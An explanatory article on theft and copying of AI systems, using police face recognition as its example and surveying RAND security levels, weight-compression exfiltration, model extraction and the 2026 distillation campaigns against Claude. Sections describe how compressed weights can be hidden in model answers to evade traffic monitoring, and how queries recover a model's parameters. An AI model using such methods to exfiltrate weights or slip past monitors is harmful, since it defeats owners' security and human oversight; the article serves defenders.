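# Can Criminals Steal or Copy AI Systems? What Cybersecurity, Data Protection and Kill Switches Can Prevent

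## What an AI system is made of, and how police use AI

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that performs a task, such as recognising a face or translating a message, by applying patterns it has learned from examples. Police forces in many countries buy or build such systems. UNICRI, the United Nations institute that studies crime and justice, writes in its *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement* that many agencies already find AI essential.

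A criminal can copy an AI system's files, build an imitation without access to those files, or use the system through someone else's login. Sometimes the data behind the system is worth more to him than the system itself. Rival companies and foreign states can do the same things for their own reasons. What they gain depends on which part they obtain.

### The parts of a face recognition system

The UK's Police National Database pools records from all 43 police forces in England and Wales and from several other agencies. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bought the database's face-matching software from Cognitec, a commercial supplier. Users can search about 19 million custody photographs and run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test.

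An officer starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a security camera, a phone or social media. Face search software turns the probe into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face, and compares it with the templates of photographs stored in a reference database. Each comparison gives a similarity score, and the faces with the highest scores go onto a candidate list. INTERPOL links the police of 196 countries, and its *Facial Recognition* describes much the same steps for its own system.

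The software that does the comparing has two parts, code and weights. Programmers write the code, which sets out the steps of the calculation. Training produces the weights, which are the numbers, often millions of them, that the calculation uses to turn an image into a template. INTERPOL and UNICRI, in their *Technical Reference Book* (2024), describe this training for faces. Developers give the model pairs of photographs labelled "same person" or "not the same person". When the model gets a pair wrong, the training program adjusts the weights, and after a great many pairs the model has learned the features that distinguish one face from another. When the finished model is later used, which engineers call inference, the weights stay fixed as it takes in a probe and produces a candidate list.

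Training data and the reference database are easy to confuse because both are collections of faces. The developer needs the training data, which are the labelled pairs, only while making the model, whereas the system searches the reference database every time an officer uses it. When a system compares a probe with stored images, police add a suspect by adding a photograph to the database. This does not change the weights, so a thief who took only the weights would not get a list of suspects. INTERPOL and UNICRI describe this design in their fuller account, and INTERPOL describes the system it runs in the same way. In another passage, however, the two organisations blur the distinction by writing that developers re-train a face system on a criminal database so that it learns to recognise suspects.

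Face recognition software lists a stored face only if its similarity score reaches a chosen match threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested how this choice affects the Cognitec software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in a reference database of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of them, but a search with no threshold also returns somebody when the person is not in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches and found the right person in 91.9% of searches. At 0.8, it made false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people who were not in it.

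The Home Office puts the success rate above 99% at the setting police use, so police seem to accept some false candidates in return for fewer misses. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained about a more accurate version because it produced fewer potential suspects.

Officers log in to these systems through accounts, using credentials (passwords, keys or tokens). Users of the database receive training. A trained operator examines the candidate matches, and an investigating officer reviews any match before anyone acts on it. These checks depend on people and procedures outside the software, so a copy of the software would run without them.

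### What a copy needs in order to run

To run the face matcher elsewhere, a thief needs the code, the weights and a computer that can handle them. These are enough to compare any two faces, but identifying someone also requires a reference database, though not necessarily the one the police use. For a study, the National Physical Laboratory ran the police version of the software against a different collection, made up of custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police and pictures of 401 participants.

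| Part | Who holds it in the UK example | Does a copy need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Cognitec, and whoever runs the database's servers | Yes |
| Weights | The same | Yes |
| Training data | Presumably Cognitec, which made the model | No |
| Reference database | The Home Office and the forces that supply the images | Only to name people, and another collection will do |
| Match threshold | Police and the Home Office | No, the new user can pick one |
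| Accounts | Officers and staff | No |

The supplier also holds a copy of the software police use, and it may be newer. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the database ran version 5.5 when Cognitec was selling 5.9. A thief who copied the police installation would therefore have got an older product than one who broke into the supplier. Models can also be replaced. The Home Office chose an algorithm from IDEMIA, a French biometrics company, for a new national facial matching service after comparing bidders' algorithms in its own test environment. Procurement like this can put working software in yet another place.

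Who can copy a model's weights depends on where they are stored. A hosted model's weights stay on the computers of its owner or a provider, and users send queries and receive answers over a network. The Police National Database works roughly this way for an individual force, whose officers see candidates and don't need the weights.

Police may host an AI system themselves or use a cloud company, which rents out computers in its own data centres. INTERPOL and UNICRI advise against the cloud for confidential data because third parties may get access to it. They consider servers on police premises safer because, they say, no third party can reach them remotely. That claim is too strong, since an intruder who has got into the force's network can reach a local server, and so can anyone with a working login.

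Other models run on a device, such as a phone or a roadside camera. They can work without a connection, but the weights are stored on the device, so anyone who takes it has a copy to work on, though that copy may be encrypted.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so there is no need to steal them. A police force can run such a model on its own machines without sharing its case files with the supplier. Criminals can download the same model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If the force trains the model further on its own cases, the new weights are private, and a thief might well want them.

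### What police use AI for

*AI and policing* (2024), a report by the EU police agency Europol, surveys police use of AI, though it mixes tools in daily use with tools Europol hopes to see. It describes two forms of face recognition. Retrospective search, which the UK database offers, compares a picture of an unknown person with stored images after the event. Live recognition scans the faces of everyone who passes a camera and compares them with a watch-list.

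INTERPOL's system dates from 2016. IDEMIA supplies the software and member countries supply the pictures. IDEMIA (2024) puts the number of pictures at 110,000, far fewer than in the British collection. In a five-day INTERPOL operation in June 2026, 28 officers and experts from 11 countries extracted 108,076 faces from material that jihadist groups had published. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, helped to remove duplicates and poor images, leaving 6,362 faces fit for a search. The operation identified 126 suspects, according to INTERPOL's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026).

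Number-plate readers learn to recognise letters and digits from thousands of labelled pictures. They turn a plate into text, which police can check against a list of wanted vehicles. Northeastern Global News reports that police also use AI to decipher plates in blurry video. INTERPOL and UNICRI point out that a reader trained only on letters and digits will not work properly on plates with symbols.

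In child abuse investigations, the difficulty is the number of images on seized devices. Software can group pictures of the same child at different ages, which helps investigators establish how long the abuse went on. It can also link two cases by recognising the same room in the background. Europol adds age estimation, to pick out videos that show minors. To find files they already know, police can use a simpler tool, the hash, a number that a program computes from a file's contents and that serves as its fingerprint. Any change to the file changes the hash drastically, so this check misses new images and altered copies. A trained model can help to find them.

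Investigators of other crimes also face large volumes of data from seized phones and computers. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised crime, and investigators have since analysed more than 115 million conversations. Europol says "advanced analytics" helped lead to 6,558 arrests, but does not say how much AI contributed compared with ordinary database searches.

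General language models, which read and write ordinary text, are not specific to policing, but Europol sees uses for them in research, summarising information and drafting reports, provided they run somewhere secure enough for sensitive material. Officers can already machine-translate their messages into English in Europol's messaging system, which connects agencies in 51 countries. Many other police uses of AI are routine. Northeastern Global News mentions transcripts of body-camera footage, and INTERPOL counts emergency call centres among the places where AI works well.

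When police buy an AI tool, the supplier usually owns the code and weights, and the police control the records. A cloud company may store the code, weights and records without owning any of them. Police may well come to hold more records. *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), from the campaign group Statewatch, describes a plan that would give Europol unprecedented access to personal data from cross-border investigations.

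### Four routes

The most direct way to steal an AI system is to steal its files. A thief copies the code and weights and moves them out of the owner's network, a step security staff call exfiltration. The thief then has an exact copy of the system and can run it indefinitely.

In model extraction, an attacker imitates a working system without needing its files. The attacker sends the system chosen queries, keeps the answers, and trains a new model to answer in the same way. The new model, called a surrogate, may imitate the original closely or poorly, and it makes some mistakes that the original does not.

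Someone who uses stolen credentials, or uses his own for a purpose the owner would forbid, is using the real system rather than a copy or an imitation. He gets only its answers, and only until somebody closes the account.

Data theft means taking the training data or the reference database. Neither can match faces by itself, but a criminal can use a collection of custody photographs without AI. Europol warns that face databases can be attractive targets for cyberattack.

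A single incident can combine these routes. An intruder on one server might take both the weights and the photographs, and an attacker may need a stolen account to send the queries that extraction requires. The routes differ in what the attacker still has after the owner cuts off access: the system, an imitation of it, answers it already gave, or the data.

Abuse of access lets criminals use an AI system without stealing it in the everyday sense. For example, a gang might give a photograph of a man it suspects of being an informer to a dishonest officer who has a valid account. The officer runs the face through the database and passes on a name. He has not broken into anything, the software has worked as its makers intended, and the code, weights and reference database are all still in place. But the gang has had the use of the system, and the man in the photograph may be in danger.

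The name is itself a police record, so in a sense the officer has stolen data. But the gang has only one answer, not the whole collection, and must come back to him to identify the next face. If he exported the photographs and names in bulk, that would be theft of data, though no exact number of records separates the two cases. If he ran a very large number of searches and someone trained a model on the results, that would be extraction.

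Three of the four routes involve copying or imitation, which leave the original in place. Because a copied model keeps running as before, the police force that owns it may learn of the loss only from traces in its network records or because the copy turns up elsewhere. Getting a file back does not reliably undo the loss, since the thief may have kept another copy. Police can cancel a stolen password, but they cannot change the faces of people in a stolen database. If they replace the model with a better one, the old copy will still work.

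## Stealing the model file, and the security that guards it

To steal the file containing a model's weights over a network, a thief has to get in, find a machine that holds the file, and send it out before anyone stops him. Someone who has the model on his own device can skip most of this work. Enthusiasts got hold of NeuralHash, an image-matching model, this way because Apple had installed it on its customers' devices.

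Intruders often get in by ordinary means, such as exploiting a flaw in software that the owner has not updated or tricking an employee into giving up a password. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), gives examples. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. The criminals behind SamSam, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, broke into computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws dating from 2010 to 2012. They had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018.

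Once inside, the thief has to find the weights. The first computer he controls is usually an ordinary office machine, so he looks for accounts with wider access and uses them to move to other machines. Any copy of the weights will do, including engineers' backups and the old versions they leave on test servers. RAND lists less secure copies like these as a separate attack route.

An attacker who gains access to the server running the model can copy the weights from its memory. Even if the file on disk is encrypted, the computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them.

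The last step is exfiltration, which means getting the stolen file out of the network. A server that answers queries has to send data out, so a thief can split the file into pieces and disguise them as normal traffic. Security staff look for unusually large transfers and connections to unfamiliar addresses. Sending the pieces slowly makes the thief harder to notice, but he then has to stay in the network longer, which gives staff more time to find him. An insider may be able to avoid the network by copying the file to a USB stick.

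### What organised criminals could manage

Much of the vocabulary for discussing these thefts comes from the RAND report that Sella Nevo and colleagues published in May 2024. They interviewed more than 30 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at leading AI companies, and drew on the interviews to list 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. Some are purely technical, such as cracking passwords, while others involve bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used most of these methods against real systems.

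RAND then defined five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop the attacker class with the same number.

| Class | Comparable to | Examples | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
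| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

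Criminals who steal for money would normally fall into the three lowest classes. The experts judged eight of the 38 vectors to be too difficult for all three, which leaves about 30 that at least some criminals or insiders might manage. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The figure of 30 overstates what a typical gang can do. RAND scored each class by its most capable member and assumed that the victim had only ordinary security. It also counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never obtained them. OC3 includes both a senior researcher with access to the model but no hacking skills and a group of ten professional hackers who have never been inside the building. A gang could combine the two by bribing the researcher. But the scores describe a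 single operation, and the chance that at least one gang succeeds is higher if many try.

A police force worried about organised crime would therefore aim for SL3. At this level, the owner keeps the weights on a few dedicated machines and gives staff access only through software that makes the file hard to copy. Sensitive steps need approval from more than one person. Security staff monitor access, run a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and hire an elite outside team to try to break in. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, so that one undiscovered flaw is not enough to let a thief reach the weights.

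RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed much more about defending against states. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable governments. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. For a force mainly worried about gangs, these disputes matter less than whether it has put the SL3 measures in place.

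There is little public information on which of these security levels AI developers have reached in 2026. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says only that most frontier developers (those that make the most advanced models) "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower levels. It says such companies can probably begin on the level 3 measures now, which suggests that not all of them have finished. These are some of the richest technology companies in the world, and there is no obvious reason to think that a small firm making number-plate readers has better security.

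RAND wrote its framework for the largest language models and assumed that their size makes theft easier to notice and prevent. Police models are usually much smaller, so this assumption fails for them.

### Shrinking the file

The weights of a very large model can fill terabytes, and sending that much data unnoticed takes a long time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a thief could shorten that time by first compressing the weights of a large language model (LLM). Developers already compress models by up to about four times to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights much further because he can accept a damaged copy and repair it later on his own computers.

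The researchers split the weights in each layer of a model into small groups. They built a codebook, a shared list of typical groups, and replaced each group with the number of the closest entry. The closest entry is only an approximation, so they compressed the remaining error the same way, repeating this step up to four times. The thief would send only the codebook and the entry numbers, which take up far less space than the weights.

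After the transfer, he would use the codebook to rebuild approximate weights and then train the model further to restore its quality. The researchers did this with a version of the open-weight model Qwen2 that has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). They trained it on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), first general text, then examples of instructions and answers. This was roughly 0.01% of the text the original developer used, so the repair cost far less than building the model.

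On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the original model scored 56.5%. A copy compressed about 14 times, which the paper rounds up to 16, scored 54.9% after the repair, and one compressed about 28 times scored 48.4%. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same training, about what guessing would achieve. The small amount of extra training therefore taught the model almost nothing that the test measures, so the copy's knowledge must have come from the stolen weights.

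A larger version with 7 billion parameters lost more. Compressing it about tenfold lowered its score from 70.5% to 48.5%, though the researchers had repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they gave the smaller model.

The paper claims that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", but it gives no test scores for models compressed more than about 28 times. Its evidence for higher figures is how closely the rebuilt weights match the originals. By that measure, compressing Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, 160 times did almost no damage, but the researchers did not check whether the model could still answer questions. Larger models seemed to compress better in their experiments, and a thief could pay for more repair training. So compression of 50 or 100 times may be possible for the largest models, but nobody has shown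 it with test results.

To find out how much compression helps a thief, the researchers imagined a careful owner who inspects all outgoing traffic. The thief can't simply send the file. He has to open fake user accounts and hide pieces of it inside the answers that the model sends them. The number of days this takes is

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the weights in bits, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the owner has a fixed chance p of discovering the theft on any given day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

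In the study's example, a thief uses 200,000 fake accounts to steal a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. A tenth of each answer can carry hidden data, and the chance of discovery is 0.1% per day. If the service sends only text, stealing the full weights takes 6,000 days and the thief almost certainly fails. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size cuts the time to about 188 days, and the thief succeeds 83% of the time. If each user also receives one image a day, the same compression cuts the time from about 118 days to less than 4.

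These odds depend heavily on the assumption that the daily risk of discovery stays the same whatever the thief does. The researchers acknowledge that sending more data each day could raise that risk, as could the heavy computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's own servers. Also, few gangs could run 200,000 convincing accounts.

### Why traffic limits do little for a small model

Most owners inspect traffic less strictly than that, so a thief might be able to send the file over an ordinary connection without setting off an alarm, for example at 1 megabyte a second.

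| Model | Size of file | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | About 23 days |
| The same model, compressed 16 times | 125 gigabytes | About 35 hours |
| The same model, compressed 50 times | 40 gigabytes | About 11 hours |
| A specialised model of 100 million parameters, 4 bytes each | 400 megabytes | Under 7 minutes |

Limits on outgoing traffic thus protect very large models far better than the smaller ones police typically use. Security staff have a reasonable chance of noticing a transfer that lasts 23 days, and even 11 hours may be enough if someone is watching at night. A thief doesn't need to compress the small model, and may finish copying it before anyone has read the first alert.

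A limit tight enough to protect the small model would make face search too slow for officers to use. To make the small model take 23 days to steal as well, a force would have to hold the server to 200 bytes a second, and a single 100-kilobyte photograph would then take more than eight minutes to arrive. A limit does more to protect the photographs themselves, because at 100 kilobytes each, the 19 million custody photographs in the UK's database would total 1.9 terabytes, nearly as much as the trillion-parameter model.

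Even for large models, RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they caused little inconvenience, while others thought they would seriously hamper legitimate users without stopping thieves.

For a small model, restricting what the server may send and to whom would help more. If it can send only candidate lists, and only to officers' computers, a thief has to hide the weights in those lists, as in the study. He would also have far fewer accounts to use on a police system than on a public chatbot. It also makes sense to raise the alarm earlier, when somebody opens the file. RAND's SL3 includes honeypots, decoys that no honest user has a reason to touch, and a fake weights file would be a cheap one.

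### Thefts and leaks so far

RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA online after Meta had given selected researchers access to them. In January 2024, the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed a customer's employee. In both cases, the weights seem to have got out through people the owner had trusted with them, without a break-in.

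The best-known incidents at a police AI supplier involved Clearview AI, an American company whose software compares a face with billions of photographs collected from the internet. In February 2020 The Daily Beast reported that an intruder had obtained Clearview's customer list, along with the number of accounts each customer had opened and searches each had run. Clearview said the intruder did not reach its servers or obtain anyone's search history.

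Two months later, TechCrunch reported that a security researcher had found a Clearview server holding the company's source code. The server required a password, but a wrong setting let anyone register as a new user. It also held keys to cloud storage where Clearview kept finished copies of its apps. Clearview said that the server had not exposed personal information, search histories or biometric data, and that no one else had got in.

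Neither incident is known to have exposed Clearview's weights or its collection of faces. The customer list mainly showed which police forces and companies used the service. The second exposure could have been much worse, because copying an AI system takes its code as well as its weights, and stolen keys can give access to other stored data. It came from a configuration mistake, which RAND also lists as an attack vector, and exploiting it would have taken very little skill.

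There is no publicly confirmed case of criminals stealing the weights of a police model. Intruders have repeatedly stolen police records, so impenetrable networks can't explain the lack of cases. Criminals may want the records more than the models. There may also have been thefts that the owners didn't notice or didn't disclose.

### The engineer who copied Google's designs

A trusted employee can do serious damage without taking the weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from the company's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026). The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer.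 The department does not mention any weights. Meanwhile, Ding was founding an AI company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, but Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). He could have received up to ten years in prison for each theft, but Miller (2026) reports a sentence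 of one year less a day.

With the espionage counts gone, this is a case of an employee stealing for companies, including his own. He needed no hacking skills, and a limit on traffic would hardly have slowed him, because the connection in the example above could transfer 2,000 pages within minutes.

Ding took what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would call know-how. Their report extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The 20 experts they consulted were most worried about people. A researcher can give away an important idea in a conference talk or a chat at a party, or someone can read it on the researcher's screen over their shoulder. A company's own AI assistant may also reveal the idea to an employee if it can read files that the employee cannot.

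The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the knowledge their work requires. This is harder than locking up a file, and employees who cannot discuss their work with colleagues find it harder to improve it. At the two highest levels, the authors also expect restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

Know-how about training models is more useful to a rival company than to a gang, because applying it takes computers, data and engineers. A gang could sell it to a buyer that has them, as the report points out. But a gang that wants to use the model itself will do better to steal the weights, which it can use right away.

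### What the protections stop, and what gets past them

Encryption scrambles the weights so that nobody can read them without a key. RAND recommends it from the lowest security level up, and at SL2 also recommends keeping all keys in a dedicated management system. Encryption protects the weights if a thief steals a disk, finds a backup or intercepts the file between two servers. It takes little computing time, but the owner has to look after the keys and can lose access to the model if one is lost.

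An intruder who steals the key can read the file. He can also wait until the model is running and the weights are in memory, then copy them from there. In the compression study, the attacker already has the unencrypted weights. Devices outside police premises can also be stolen along with their keys. A roadside camera that has to restart by itself after a power cut must store its key on board, so if it is stolen, the weights are only as safe as the chip that holds the key.

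Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model is running. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts whatever leaves it for the computer's memory. Before the owner releases the key, the chip sends a signed statement identifying the program running in the protected area, and the owner's system checks that it is the approved one. An administrator or intruder who controls the rest of the machine then finds only encrypted data in memory. This would answer part of INTERPOL and UNICRI's objection to cloud companies, since the company's staff could not read the weights either.

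RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 RAND described it as at an early stage and not ready for everyday use. The owner needs chips that support it and must adapt the software to run on them. RAND requires it only from SL4 up, the level for state attackers, so a force that mainly fears gangs could reasonably deal with other weaknesses first.

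This protection also has limits. If the approved program contains a flaw, an attacker may be able to use it to extract the weights from the protected area. Attackers with access to the hardware can try to open the chip or deduce its secrets from signals such as its power consumption. And because the model still has to answer its users, someone can try to imitate it from its answers.

Separation of duties helps protect the weights against dishonest employees and stolen accounts by requiring a second person to approve any request to export them. A gang that has bribed one administrator or stolen one password still can't export the weights. The rule causes delays, which are worst when something breaks at night and only one engineer is on duty. A small police technical unit may not have two people qualified to judge a request. The rule fails if both people are dishonest or if the second approves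 requests without checking them, and it doesn't protect a copy left on a forgotten test server.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the number must be cut to a few dozen at most, and others called this unnecessary or impossible. Software that lets staff use the model but not copy it eases the disagreement, because many people can then work with the weights while very few can take them. A police officer who runs a face search already works this way. The documents in the Ding case would have been much harder to protect like this, since engineers have to read designs to work on them.

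All of these measures may be wasted if the supplier is careless. The Home Office's own security cannot protect the copy of the UK's face matcher that Cognitec holds. At SL2, RAND asks organisations to review their suppliers' security, and at SL3 to require that it match their own. A police force can write this into a contract and send auditors, but it will probably pay more, and some small suppliers will drop out. Even a thorough audit shows only how secure the supplier was on the day of the visit, and the supplier has suppliers too. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, even the least capable attackers can exploit weaknesses in the free, publicly available software on which most AI development relies.

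Brown and colleagues also tested protections built into the weights. They trained a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10%. Another method keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The researchers found a mathematical way to realign the pieces, although rebuilding an entire model proved much harder than rebuilding one layer.

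The researchers' most promising method was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when the owner installed that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after training the model further. A watermark does not prevent theft, but if a copy turns up on a criminal's computer, police could use the watermark to identify the server it came from and whether to investigate the owner's staff or the supplier's. The researchers did not test whether a thief who knows about the watermark can remove it.

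## Copying a model by collecting its answers

Encryption and guarded servers protect a model's files, but each answer a hosted model gives its users still reveals some information about its weights. An attacker can calculate the weights of a very simple model exactly from a few answers. With a large model, the attacker can instead collect thousands or millions of answers and train another model on them to imitate the original.

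### A model with three unknown numbers

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models in use. Banks have long used it to estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the total is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and the probability is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

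An attacker who sees only the probabilities can reverse the second formula to calculate the total z. It equals the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), called the log-odds. He can then find all three unknown numbers with three queries.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 |

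The first query sets both inputs to zero, which leaves only the bias. Each of the other queries sets one input to 1, so the change in the log-odds is that input's weight. With the bias and both weights, the attacker can calculate the model's answer to any query. For (1, 1), the log-odds are 1.5 and the probability is 0.818, the same as the original model's output.

A logistic regression with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so an attacker can recover them all with d + 1 well-chosen queries. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed this in 2016, in an early study of extracting models from commercial prediction services. A model with 50 inputs would take 51 queries, which a person could type in by hand.

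The attack depends on getting exact probabilities. Suppose the service replied only "yes" when the probability was above one half and "no" otherwise. The same three queries would return no, yes and no, and the attacker would have to search for the points where the answer changes. With x₂ at zero, it changes at x₁ = 0.5, which he could find to within a thousandth in ten queries by halving the interval each time. With x₁ at zero, it changes at x₂ = 2, which would take about ten more. The line through those two points separates every yes from every no, so he could then predict all the model's decisions. He still couldn't recover the weights, because doubling all three numbers wouldn't move the line.

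### Training a surrogate

Face matchers and language models have millions or billions of weights in many layers, so attackers can't simply solve for them and usually train an imitation instead. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of some commercial language models from the models' answers, but not a whole model.

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. A developer normally has to pay people to label training pictures, but the attacker has the original model label them and pays only for the queries.

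The best pictures for training a surrogate resemble those the original model learned from, but attackers rarely have them. Researchers have also built surrogates using pictures of related subjects, unrelated pictures, or only computer-generated ones. The form of the answers also matters. A surrogate can learn more from a probability for every category than from a label alone, because the probabilities show which wrong answers the model nearly gave. Some services also return an explanation that highlights the parts of the picture that influenced the answer. An attacker can save effort by starting with a model that someone else has trained on similar pictures.

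There is no standard figure for how many queries it takes to copy a model this way. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. They concluded that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared, because researchers had made different assumptions about the data available, the kind of answers the model gives and how much the attacker knows about the original. Work on models other than image classifiers was too scattered for general conclusions. There is therefore little evidence about face matchers, which compare pictures instead of sorting them into fixed categories. A program that flags suspected abuse images is closer to the image classifiers that researchers have studied.

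*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers can reduce the number of queries by using early answers to choose later queries. This is why ten queries were enough, in the yes-or-no example above, to find a point that a blind search might have needed hundreds to find.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate can be good in two different ways. Its accuracy is the share of test items it gets right, and its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, whether right or wrong:

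accuracy = correct answers ÷ N

fidelity = answers that match the original's ÷ N

where N is the number of test items. In one test, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, had a surrogate judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. It was right on 76.4% of them and agreed with the original on 78.3%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the surrogate had learned a good deal, but it still disagreed with the original on more than one sentence in five.

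A criminal who wants to search for faces or read number plates himself needs an accurate copy, but it doesn't have to fail on the same pictures as the police version. A seller of pirated software also needs accuracy, because his customers will want something that works.

Someone who wants to know in advance what a police system will miss needs a surrogate with high fidelity, particularly on the system's mistakes. A high overall agreement rate can be misleading. If the original and the surrogate are each right 99% of the time, they agree on at least 98% of items even if they share no mistakes. In that case, the surrogate would be useless for predicting the original's failures.

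Researchers therefore use a third measure, transferability. They alter inputs until the surrogate gets them wrong, then count how many also fool the original. Attackers value transferability because it lets them experiment on a surrogate in private, whereas repeated trials on the real system might attract attention. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) states that a surrogate can also help an attacker recover some of the training data.

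### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. For a language model, they write many prompts, collect the original's responses and train the new model to produce similar text. They can prompt the original to write out its reasoning, which gives the new model worked examples. They can also have the original grade the new model's attempts and use the grades in further training.

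Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed public account of distillation without the owner's consent. Anthropic, an American company, makes the Claude language models and does not sell access to them in China. In February it accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude to train their own models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
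|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies that avoid politically censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with an average of roughly 690 exchanges per account. They got much of their access through proxy services, which resell the use of American models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the distillation prompts with requests from unrelated customers, and opened a new account when Anthropic closed one.

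Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and saw the company switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These are Anthropic's own findings, and it has an interest in them, since it argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, made similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that used 100,000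 queries.

On 23 April the White House sent government departments a memorandum, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises. Michael Kratsios, who heads that office, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. He promised to share information with companies and help them coordinate, measures that left Lawfare's writers "underwhelmed". He wrote only that the copies "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

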